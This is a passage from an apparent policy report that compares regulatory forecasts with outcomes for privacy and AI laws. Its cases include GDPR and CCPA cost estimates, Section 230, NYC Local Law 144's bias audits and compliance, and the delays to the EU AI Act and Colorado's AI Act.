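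CNIL puts more weight on a 2024 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente, which it says found a 2.1 percent fall in European technology firms' profits but no fall in their sales. It considers ECIPE's forecast unconfirmed and thinks nobody can yet convincingly estimate the GDPR's effect on GDP. Most studies cover advertising and other digital businesses, so applying their results to factories or hotels would overstate the cost. According to the conference summary that CNIL published in October 2025, the law had various economic effects but no substantial and lasting negative effect on the market.

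CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and Amazon has an interest in the more critical one that Decarolis and Firullo reached. The two sides agree that companies paid substantial costs. CNIL thinks most of these came at the start. Decarolis and Firullo, who interviewed industry experts, report that the largest costs recur because companies have to keep working out what general principles require.

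A privacy law can be expensive for some firms while regulators fail to enforce it against others, although CNIL also argues that critics cannot make both complaints about the same country. Decarolis and Firullo describe large companies bearing the full cost of compliance while many smaller ones neglect their duties and face little supervision. If they are right, few firms have costs close to the average.

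Benefits are even harder to compare with a forecast, because the Commission's €2.3 billion figure did not include any. CNIL's economists have since estimated that the duty to tell people about data breaches prevented identity theft worth €585 million to €1.4 billion across the EU. They took the size of the effect from American research on similar laws, so their estimate is closer to a new forecast than to a measurement. CNIL also cites a British estimate that consumers would pay £1.1 billion a year for more control over their data, but this does not show that the GDPR gave them that control.

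### Effects that forecasters missed

Forecasters did consider innovation. The European Parliament's *Data Protection Review* (2012), a rapid study for one of its committees, looked at how the proposal might affect profiling, cloud computing and privacy-friendly technologies. Legislators could therefore have known from the start that the law might discourage some data-based products, but they had no estimate of the size of the effect. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted in 2012 that a third of the apps in one store would disappear.

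The European Commission expected a single set of rules to increase competition by lowering barriers for new entrants. At first, websites instead dropped smaller suppliers and kept the largest, presumably because a well-known supplier with a big legal department seemed safer. This effect later faded, so a study from the summer of 2018 would also have misled legislators, by overstating the lasting harm to competition.

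The large number of consent requests on websites also seems to have surprised people. Decarolis and Firullo attribute most of them to an older EU law on electronic communications, which covers cookies. The GDPR tightened the definition of consent that the older law uses. Assessments that examine one law at a time can easily miss such combined effects.

### California's $55 billion

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people see and delete the data that companies hold about them and stop companies from selling it. Legislators passed it in a hurry in 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. California's attorney general had to write detailed rules for it, which required a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment (SRIA). A consultancy, Berkeley Economic Advising and Research, finished the assessment in August 2019. It estimated that companies would spend up to $55 billion, about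 1.8 percent of the state's economic output, on initial compliance with the statute itself. The consultants treated that cost as the baseline and estimated that the attorney general's rules would add $467 million to $16.5 billion over about a decade.

They assumed that initial compliance would cost $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees, $100,000 for one with 20 to 100, $450,000 for one with up to 500, and $2 million for anything larger. They put the number of firms covered at anywhere from 15,643 to 570,066. The $55 billion fits the top of that range:

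$55 billion ÷ 570,066 firms = about $96,500 per firm

If each of those firms paid the smallest amount, the total would be $28.5 billion. The other $26.5 billion is the extra that firms with 20 or more employees would pay.

The highest count of covered businesses is 36 times the lowest because of how legislators defined the term. The law covered companies with more than $25 million in yearly revenue, as well as smaller ones that handled the personal information of 50,000 consumers, households or devices a year, an average of 137 a day. A modest website that recorded its visitors' internet addresses might reach that number, and nobody had a list of such websites. The consultants had to assume what share of small firms would qualify, and the top of their range assumed roughly three quarters.

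| Firms covered | Cost per firm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 570,066 | $96,500 on average | $55 billion |
| 15,643 | $2 million, as for the largest firms | $31 billion |
| 15,643 | $450,000, as for mid-sized firms | $7 billion |

The last two rows apply a single cost per firm to the smallest count, since firms that qualify by revenue alone tend to be large. The estimates range from $7 billion to $55 billion without any change to the assumed costs per firm, which are also uncertain. In 2020 voters approved a ballot measure that raised the 50,000 threshold to 100,000 and dropped devices from the count. The original definition therefore lasted only three years, and many of the small firms included in the $55 billion estimate no longer had to comply after that.

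No one appears to have measured what Californian companies actually spent. State economic statistics don't help, because the pandemic began within weeks of the law taking effect. Many large firms had also just paid to comply with the GDPR and could reuse that work. The $55 billion estimate is probably too high for the same reason OSHA's coke oven estimate was. It assumes that hundreds of thousands of small firms would comply promptly and at full price, which would have required them to know that the law covered them.

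### Why privacy forecasts err differently

American agencies overestimated the total cost of environmental rules more often than they underestimated it. The Commission, by contrast, very likely underestimated the cost of the GDPR, because it forecast a saving that left out most of the new costs. California's estimate was probably too high. Two estimates are too few to establish a general tendency for privacy rules, but the reasons for the errors are fairly clear.

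The forecasters had different incentives. EPA expects industry to challenge its rules in court, so it benefits from an estimate that is hard to attack as too low. The Commission was presenting a reform to governments and companies worried about red tape, so a projected saving helped its case. Its staff were open about what they had counted, but few people who repeated the €2.3 billion figure mentioned that it covered only paperwork.

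Environmental estimates also benefit from revision. An American agency publishes a proposed rule with its estimated cost, companies object, and the agency often revises both. The Commission attached its 2012 estimate to a draft that legislators then negotiated for four years. They changed many provisions, including who needed a data protection officer, but the estimate stayed the same.

Technology lowers the cost of cutting pollution, as the scrubbers did, and engineers can copy a cheaper method from one plant to the next. But if Decarolis and Firullo are right that companies spend most on interpreting general principles, the cost of complying with privacy laws will not fall much until regulators and courts settle what those principles mean. Software has since automated some routine work, such as answering requests for personal data, so part of the cost may fall as it did for scrubbers.

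AI laws that require risk assessments, documentation and human review look more like the GDPR than like a limit on sulphur dioxide, so it would be a mistake to assume from the environmental record that they will cost less than the official figure. It is safer to check which costs and how many firms the assessor counted. An estimate is likely to be too low if it counts only paperwork, or only firms that already comply. If it assumes that every small firm will comply from the first day, its cost figure is likely to be too high, and its forecast of the benefits will be too high as well.

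## Could forecasters foresee enforcement and compliance?

An assessor who assumes that every small firm will obey a law from the first day is forecasting compliance, usually without defending the forecast. Red-teamers think people can make better forecasts by reading the bill and asking what each official and company stands to gain. Supporters of adaptable laws reply that the results depend on particular judges, budgets and officials, which nobody can learn about from a bill's text.

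Legislators have regulated the internet since the 1990s, and people publicly predicted how several of their laws would work. Few of the predictions included probabilities, which Brier scores require, but most are specific enough to compare with what happened.

### A missing word in Section 230

In May 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of a user's allegedly defamatory post because Prodigy screened its message boards. Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, thought this punished companies for trying to keep their services clean. That August they proposed protecting online services from such lawsuits, predicting that the services would then do more to remove offensive material. The House approved the proposal 420 to 4, and it became law in February 1996 as Section 230. Its main sentence bars courts from treating an online service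 as the "publisher or speaker" of what someone else posted.

Defamation law also covered distributors, such as bookshops, which were liable only if they knew or had reason to know what they were selling. Section 230 did not mention distributors, and Kenneth Zeran's case tested whether it protected them. In April 1995 an anonymous America Online (AOL) user advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Zeran's telephone number. Within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Zeran complained to AOL and later sued it for responding too slowly. In November 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after he complained.

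Cox and Wyden correctly predicted that online services would remove a great deal of content, although advertisers and users also gave the services reasons to. They did not predict that, after the Zeran ruling, a service that ignored complaints would have the same protection as one that acted on them. A red-teamer playing AOL's lawyer in 1996 could have quickly noticed the missing word, but predicting how a court would fill the gap would have been much harder, since both readings were reasonable. As late as 2020, Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that the courts had read the immunity too broadly. Cooke's method would have suited this question, because defamation lawyers could have answered seed questions about past cases, but nobody ran such a panel.

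### Laws that people could step out of

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which has applied since April 2000, requires a website to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. A website for a general audience has this duty only if it actually knows the user is a child. Many websites therefore ask for a date of birth and turn away anyone under 13, which gives children a reason to lie. In *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (2011), danah boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents. Facebook's minimum age was 13, but 55 percent of the parents with a 12-year-old said the child had an account. About three quarters of the parents who said this had helped create the account.

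Video makers later made a forecast about COPPA that researchers could partly check. In September 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle charges that YouTube had collected children's data without consent. From January 2020, channel owners had to label videos that were "made for kids", and YouTube stopped showing personalised advertisements on them. In autumn 2019, owners of family channels told reporters they expected to lose most of their income, some as much as 90 percent.

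In *COPPAcalypse?* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Tesary Lin and colleagues compared 5,066 leading American channels before and after the change. Channels for children produced 13 percent less content than they otherwise would have, and their views fell by 22 percent. Output fell much less than the predictions of ruin suggested, but the study did not observe channels' earnings, so it could not test the 90 percent forecast. Channel owners had an incentive to sound alarmed before the rules were settled. They also chose the labels themselves, and the FTC was slow to challenge wrong ones. In September 2025, more than five years after the labels began, Disney agreed to pay $10 million over mislabelled videos.

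Europe's cookie rule gave companies a similar choice. In November 2009 the EU required websites to get consent before storing most cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a visitor. That month Struan Robertson, a lawyer who edited the legal news site OUT-LAW, predicted that even law-abiding businesses would be tempted to bend such a foolish rule. The text made it easy to bend because an explanatory passage said that users could express consent through their browser settings. A company could therefore argue that anyone who had left the settings alone had agreed.

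Robertson's forecast held up well. *4 Years of EU Cookie Law* (Trevisan, Traverso and colleagues, 2019) tested about 35,000 websites and found that 49 percent installed tracking cookies before the visitor had consented. Robertson had read the text and asked what a business would do in response, which is close to what Chilson recommends. But he gave no percentage, and a legislator who expected a tenth of websites to break the law might have voted differently from one who expected half to.

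### Offences that enforcers rarely charged

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 let American companies send unsolicited commercial email as long as they identified themselves honestly and let people opt out. In November 2003 Spamhaus, a group that tracks spammers, warned that Congress was about to legalise spam and that companies would take advantage. Spam did keep coming, but largely not for the reason Spamhaus gave. MX Logic, a company that filtered email, found that only about 3 percent of the spam it examined in 2004 complied with the Act. Spammers did not need legal permission, since they were hard to trace and already ignored other laws.

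In August 2003, while Congress was considering a national do-not-spam list, FTC chairman Timothy Muris advised consumers not to waste their time signing up, because spammers would not obey it. His agency would have to enforce the law. Similarly, nudge-unit staff, who saw ordinary trials every day, were the best forecasters of those trials.

Prosecutors gave Congress a similar warning about the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) of 2018. The act removed some of Section 230's protection and created a federal crime of running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Representative Ann Wagner, its House sponsor, predicted that it would produce more prosecutions and convictions. On 27 February 2018, the day the House voted, the Justice Department warned in a letter that part of the bill would add to what prosecutors had to prove.

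*Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that federal prosecutors had used FOSTA's new offence only once by March 2021, almost three years after enactment. Prosecutors told GAO that the offence was still new and that they had succeeded with older charges such as racketeering and money laundering. Congress could have foreseen this, because the government had used existing laws to shut down Backpage, the best-known website for commercial sex advertisements, on 6 April 2018, five days before the president signed FOSTA.

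The number of prosecutions would still have been a poor guide to FOSTA's effects. Digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had predicted that websites would remove lawful material to be safe. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements in March 2018, two days after the Senate passed the bill and before anyone could have charged it under the new offence. For Craigslist, a free section was not worth even a small risk of a prison sentence for its managers. A forecast of compliance has to compare what a company loses by obeying with what it risks by not obeying, and one can be much larger than the other.

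### What New York City required

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best case for testing forecasts about AI laws, because people made predictions before it applied and researchers and auditors later checked the results. The City Council passed it 38 to 4 on 10 November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. After two postponements and two rounds of rulemaking, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023.

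The law covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that uses techniques such as machine learning to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one has three duties, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out:

- to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year
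- to post a summary of the latest audit on its website
- to tell candidates that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women, the selection rates are 30 and 22.5 percent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign that a hiring practice needs investigating.

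Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not forbid a low one. Careful readers missed this at the time. Brookings' *Why New York City is cracking down on AI in hiring* predicted that the city would fine both employers and vendors for "undisclosed or biased AI use". But the law puts duties on employers and employment agencies, not vendors, and gives the city no power to fine anyone for a biased result. Fines for breaking the three duties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

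### What people predicted

On 11 November 2021, the day after the vote, the civil rights group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P., 2021) urged a veto, predicting that the bill would "rubber-stamp" discrimination and increase the use of biased software. The following week, the Associated Press story *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools* (O'Brien, 2021) included several more forecasts.

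Alexandra Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said the council had chosen a weak and vague standard that could give vendors a "fig leaf". She also objected that the audits ignored age and disability. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, thought vendors would find the requirements "very easy to meet" but had more hope for the notices, which she expected to reveal the features that tools use to judge people. The Greater New York Chamber of Commerce did not expect employers to find the law a burden. Frida Polli, whose company Pymetrics sold hiring software and already published fairness audits, had lobbied for the bill.

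These critics mostly objected to the audit's content. They said less about which employers would have to do one, which was unclear because the text didn't define "substantially assist". DCWP defined the term in its final rules of April 2023. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

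Suppose an employer scores candidates by giving 40 percent of the weight to the software, 30 percent to an interview and 30 percent to experience. That employer needs an audit. Another employer that gives the same software 33 percent, the interview 34 percent and experience 33 percent does not. A red-teamer playing the second employer's lawyer would have found this within an hour of seeing the rules. Givens also saw this, and in *A Hiring Law Blazes a Path for A.I. Regulation* (Lohr, 2023), published in The New York Times six weeks before enforcement began, she complained that the rules left out the main way employers use such software, in which a manager makes the final choice.

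### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers working with Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits in the autumn of 2023. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers then checked their findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices in total.

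| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a job open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without one | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is outside the law's definition. It may never have heard of the law or still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it chose not to publish or that the students could not find, and it may send its notices by email. Some of these are violations and some are not, and nobody outside the company can tell which applies. The researchers call this condition "null compliance" and do not conclude that 95 percent of employers broke the law.

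The compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 267 employers used covered tools. If only the 14 with New York jobs and a published audit did, compliance with the audit duty was 100 percent. If half did, it was about 10 percent, and if all did, 5 percent. A 2021 forecast that half of covered employers would comply therefore could not be proved right or wrong. But anyone could have checked a forecast that fewer than a tenth of large employers would have an audit on their websites by the end of 2023, and it would have been right.

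Employers' replies show how much the definition mattered. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but used them elsewhere, and the researchers count its stopping as a possible benefit. Another posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its software was not covered.

The published results look suspiciously good. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audit reports, 377 were 0.8 or higher, but in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several audit firms also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The researchers say companies do this because a low ratio on their website could help federal officials or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case, and the law offers no protection against that.

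In 2021, a legislator's staff could have calculated the incentive to comply using only the bill's penalty clause and a quoted audit price. At the maximum of $1,500 a day, one violation costs $547,500 a year. If an audit costs $30,000, as in the invented hiring bill, an employer who cares only about the fine would pay for it once the yearly chance of that penalty exceeded 5.5 percent. At the minimum of $500 a day, the chance would have to exceed 16 percent. Few employers can have expected either, and the risk of a lawsuit over a bad audit result raises the threshold further.

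The table compares the forecasts with what the students and later researchers found.

| Forecast | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors will find the requirements "very easy to meet" | Stoyanovich, November 2021 | 377 of 386 published ratios reached 0.8, but employers could withhold bad ones |
| Notices will reveal what the tools look at | Stoyanovich, November 2021 | 13 of 391 employers posted a notice, and three notices named the types of data used |
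| Employers will not find the law a burden | Greater New York Chamber of Commerce, November 2021 | Probably right for most, since so few published an audit |
| Employers will use more biased software | S.T.O.P., November 2021 | Unknown, because nobody has a list of the tools in use |
| The rules leave out the main way employers use the software | Givens, May 2023 | 23 of the 26 employers that replied said the law did not cover them |

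The clearest forecasting error was about the notices. Stoyanovich, a critic of the audits, had thought disclosure was the best part of the law, but the students had trouble finding the notices. In searches that found no notice, they clicked through an average of 17 pages. Some statements that looked like notices only said that the company did not use such tools.

### One problem or seventeen

In an audit published on 2 December 2025, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller concluded that DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective.

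DCWP relied on complaints and received two in two years, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The auditors called 311, the city's helpline, posing as people with a complaint. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of these calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

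A rough calculation suggests that two complaints was about as many as anyone should have expected. Suppose that unaudited tools score 100,000 applicants, that 2 percent of them realise it, and that 1 percent of those call the city. That makes 20 calls, and if a quarter get through, five reach DCWP. The first three numbers are invented, but applicants can hardly report a missing audit if the employer has not told them about the tool.

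DCWP also did one review of its own, covering 32 companies, and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and the public posting. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for the help it had arranged.

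The 17 potential violations do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because one company can have several problems and the auditors called them only potential. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 came from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had already published an audit. The sample was therefore limited to employers that had made an effort, and it left out those that had published nothing, the employers critics worried about most.

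In June 2025, before the audit came out, the agency's commissioner explained some of this to the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025). Mayuga said that DCWP had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga also cited the small number of complaints and described the agency's approach as "education-first". In December 2021, anyone could have learned about the lack of expertise and money by asking the agency's staff.

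In its reply to the audit, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another, promising clearer instructions for complaints and better reviews of audits. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Without those two changes, a small number of complaints will still look like a sign of compliance.

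### A new commissioner

DLA Piper advised clients in January 2026 that they might expect "a new phase of stringent enforcement". Law firms sell compliance advice and so have an incentive to predict enforcement, but this forecast had some support. Zohran Mamdani had just become mayor, and the new commissioner, Samuel Levine, had run consumer protection at the FTC.

By May the agency had 409 staff and permission to employ 561, the most in its history. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026) listed the results of the first months for the City Council, including $5 million from delivery companies and $1.5 million from Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees. The list did not include Local Law 144. The agency had the will and the means to bring cases, and it brought them over unpaid wages, unpredictable shifts and hidden fees, where it could name the victims and count their losses.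 Chilson expects enforcers to look for winnable cases, and a case over an unposted audit has neither a large, obviously guilty defendant nor a victim who knows about the violation.

New York City's enforcement may be increasing. Council members introduced a bill in May to create an AI oversight office inside DCWP with its own complaint portal, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect workers. In October Levine set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, tells companies to inventory their automated employment tools. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warns employers not to mistake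 quiet enforcement for low risk. Forecasters in 2021 could not have known who would be mayor in 2026, so any forecast of enforcement five years ahead should have given a wide range.

### How much was in the text

Most of the compliance problems were visible before July 2023. The law set no minimum ratio, created no public register of audits and gave applicants no right to sue under it. The rules also let employers avoid the definition by changing how much weight they gave a tool's output. A red-teamer who read these provisions together would have predicted that employers would publish few audits and that the published results would look favorable. The same approach would have worked for the cookie rule, which also left companies to interpret their own duties.

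Enforcement was harder to predict from the text of the law. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the agency has this power and rarely used it. If the auditors are right, the agency relied on complaints because of its budget, its inexperience and its other work. Someone could have predicted that in 2021 by asking DCWP's staff, just as the Justice Department could have predicted how FOSTA would be enforced. An impact assessment might also have caught the problem if it had listed the staff and training the agency needed and shown that nobody was going to pay for them. Prediction markets would probably have added little, because so few people bet on how officials will carry out a law.

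Courts have not yet changed Local Law 144. The Zeran ruling came 21 months after Section 230 became law, but it took someone with a serious injury to sue. Applicants who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to sue, so a judge may never rule on what "substantially assist" means.

*Null Compliance* recommends defining a covered tool by its purpose, so that any software that scores or ranks applicants needs an audit, however much weight the employer gives it. It also recommends that employers file audits in one public place. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, Connecticut's SB 5, enacted in 2026, requires written notices instead of audits, starting in October 2027 and only where the software's output is a "substantial factor" in the decision. Employers will again judge for themselves whether their software meets that test. Researchers who look for these notices in 2028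 will probably find few, and they will not be able to tell how many are missing unless the state collects the notices or a list of the tools in use.

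## Do AI laws take effect as enacted?

Researchers can look for Connecticut's hiring notices in 2028 only if the state's law applies in October 2027 as written. People who forecast costs, enforcement or compliance usually assume that a law will apply as enacted, but that assumption was wrong for the two best-known AI laws of 2024. The European Union postponed the main duties of its AI Act six days before they were due to apply, and Colorado repealed its AI Act without ever applying it.

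### The standards the AI Act relied on

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties started in stages. Companies selling high-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring, had to comply from 2 August 2026. Makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI, such as medical devices, had another year.

The Act describes these duties in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can't tell from that word how to measure accuracy or what score is enough. Taylor Wessing's *2026 the year AI grows up*, a law firm's overview, describes companies reading the Act's principles and asking how to comply. Under EU product law, the details normally come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the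 EU's Official Journal, officials presume that a company following it meets the matching legal duty. A company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method works.

In May 2023, before legislators had agreed on the EU AI Act, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the supporting standards by 30 April 2025, 15 months before the first duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. If companies need a year to adapt their products, that left about three months for delays. To meet the deadline, committees also had to agree within two years on how to test a technology with few established measures.

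The committees writing technical standards for the EU AI Act could not finish them on time. National delegations have to reach broad agreement on each draft and then answer public comments on it, and legislators were still changing the Act while the committees worked. The committees also had to write much of the material afresh, because existing international standards on AI risk mostly addressed risks to the organisation using the AI, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. In October 2025 the two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, agreed to shorten their procedure, aiming to have the standards ready around the end of 2026, months after companies should have started following them.

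Governments were late too. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, but only nine of the 27 had fully done so by June 2026, according to the news site Forkast (2026). The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline to give companies guidance on which systems count as high-risk (Andrews, *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*).

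### Who forecast the delay

In early June 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the EU "should not rule out" postponing parts of the AI Act if standards and guidelines were not ready (Roccia, *A view from Brussels*). After a meeting of ministers, Andrews judged in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that a delay looked more likely. But in July the Commission's spokesman said, "There is no grace period. There is no pause," according to MEXC (2025), a cryptocurrency exchange's news page.

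The clearest forecast came on 29 July 2025, when *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act* (2025), from the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, said that pressure from inside the EU and from the United States would "likely" force the EU to delay or amend the Act. A week later, in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*, Bertuzzi (2025) expected no decision before September. The Commission announced its proposal in November.

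None of these people gave a probability, and nobody else appears to have published one. If Stratfor's "likely" meant 55 to 90 percent, its Brier score would be between 0.20 and 0.01. A reader who believed the spokesman and put the chance of a delay at 10 percent would have scored 0.81. Stratfor's forecast was easy to satisfy, since any amendment would have counted, however small.

The forecast may have been right about the delay but wrong to attribute it to American pressure. According to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed the rules, late standards and late national authorities threatened to raise companies' costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. The preamble does not mention American pressure, but that proves little because legislators would be unlikely to put it in a legal text.

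The summer 2025 forecasts also came more than a year after the Parliament approved the Act, too late to inform the vote. The three months of slack in the timetable were already visible when the Parliament voted, and a forecaster could have checked how long CEN and CENELEC had taken over earlier requests. PhilippSchoenegger asked on Metaculus when the Act would pass, but could just as easily have asked when it would apply.

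### From a floating date to a fixed one

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November 2025, would delay the high-risk duties until standards and other help were available. *A view from Brussels*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the duties would start six months after the Commission confirmed that this help was adequate, or 12 months after for AI in regulated products. If the Commission never confirmed it, the duties would start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

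This design would have made the law wait for what it depends on, which supporters of adaptable laws might like. But companies could not have planned for a date that the Commission had yet to choose, and the Commission would have been judging whether guidance that it was itself late in writing was ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes how the Parliament and the member states removed the trigger and kept the two final dates. The new dates are certain, but they could again come before the standards are ready.

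The Commission had not carried out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options worth comparing. Legislators then compared two options and chose a fixed date instead of the floating date the Commission had proposed.

Companies had little warning of the result. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reported that talks broke down after 12 hours on 28 April 2026, about three months before the original date, and raised the question of whether companies should stop planning on an extension. *Rewriting the rules of AI* (Fazlioglu, 2026) reports that negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

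The table gives the main changes, most of which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also sets out.

| Duty or ban | In the Act of 2024 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated media, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
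| Making sure staff understand AI | February 2025 | Companies must only support their staff's learning |
| Ban on systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The amendment therefore added two bans while postponing other duties. The change in the fourth row also means that part of a forecast no longer holds. The Commission had expected its package's largest saving to come from completely removing companies' duty on staff knowledge. Legislators kept a weaker version, so companies will still spend something on it.

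The postponement also changes how many systems the law will ever cover. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until someone substantially modifies them, except those meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The 2024 Act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to qualify. The exemption applies to a system's design rather than to each copy, so a vendor that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards.

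In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said that a hiring system released before December 2027 might stay outside the law indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament, called the exemption a loophole. Its size depends on how often vendors redesign their products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 hiring systems are on sale on the new date and that each year vendors substantially modify a quarter of those still exempt. The law would cover 250 of the old systems after one year and 578 after three. If vendors modified only a twentieth each year, it would cover 143 after three. Forecasters who move their compliance estimates 16 months later without lowering them will probably overestimate compliance.

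### Colorado's law, which never applied

Colorado was the first American state to pass a broad AI law. SB 24-205 required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful unequal treatment by software. When Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024, he objected to its "complex compliance regime" and said legislators should amend it before it took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). He soon set up a working group to propose changes.

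An attempt to amend the Colorado AI Act failed in the 2025 regular session. That August, in a special session, legislators postponed the application date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to stop the law, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on its side. The law firm Jenner & Block's analysis, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, predicted that the suit might revive efforts to amend or postpone the law, without saying how likely that was.

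On 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the state's AI law until the court had ruled on xAI's request to block it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the attorney general, xAI and the Justice Department had jointly requested the pause. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Governor Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, 17 days later.

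| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk programme and assess each system's impact every year | Yes | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Tell people that software helps to decide about them | Yes | Yes |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Offer a human review | Yes | Yes, where commercially reasonable |

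The duties that legislators deleted would probably have cost companies the most, because they required continuous work on every system. A correct estimate of the cost of complying with SB 24-205 as enacted would have included these duties, which nobody now has to perform.

The new law is due to apply on 1 January 2027, but that date could also be delayed. The April order covers any law that replaced SB 24-205, and xAI signalled that it would file a new request. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the attorney general on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to wait at least 12 months after publishing final rules. The attorney general's draft kept the date, but his office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objected that the promise is not binding.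 The duties may well start on time with very little enforcement, so a forecaster would have to score timing and enforcement separately.

### Three fiscal notes and a jobs forecast

The nonpartisan Colorado Legislative Council Staff estimated for legislators what SB 24-205 would cost the state. It published a *Fiscal Note* (2024) in April, a *Revised Fiscal Note* (2024) in May, and a *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) in August, after the governor had signed the bill. Each time, the staff concluded that no agency needed extra money.

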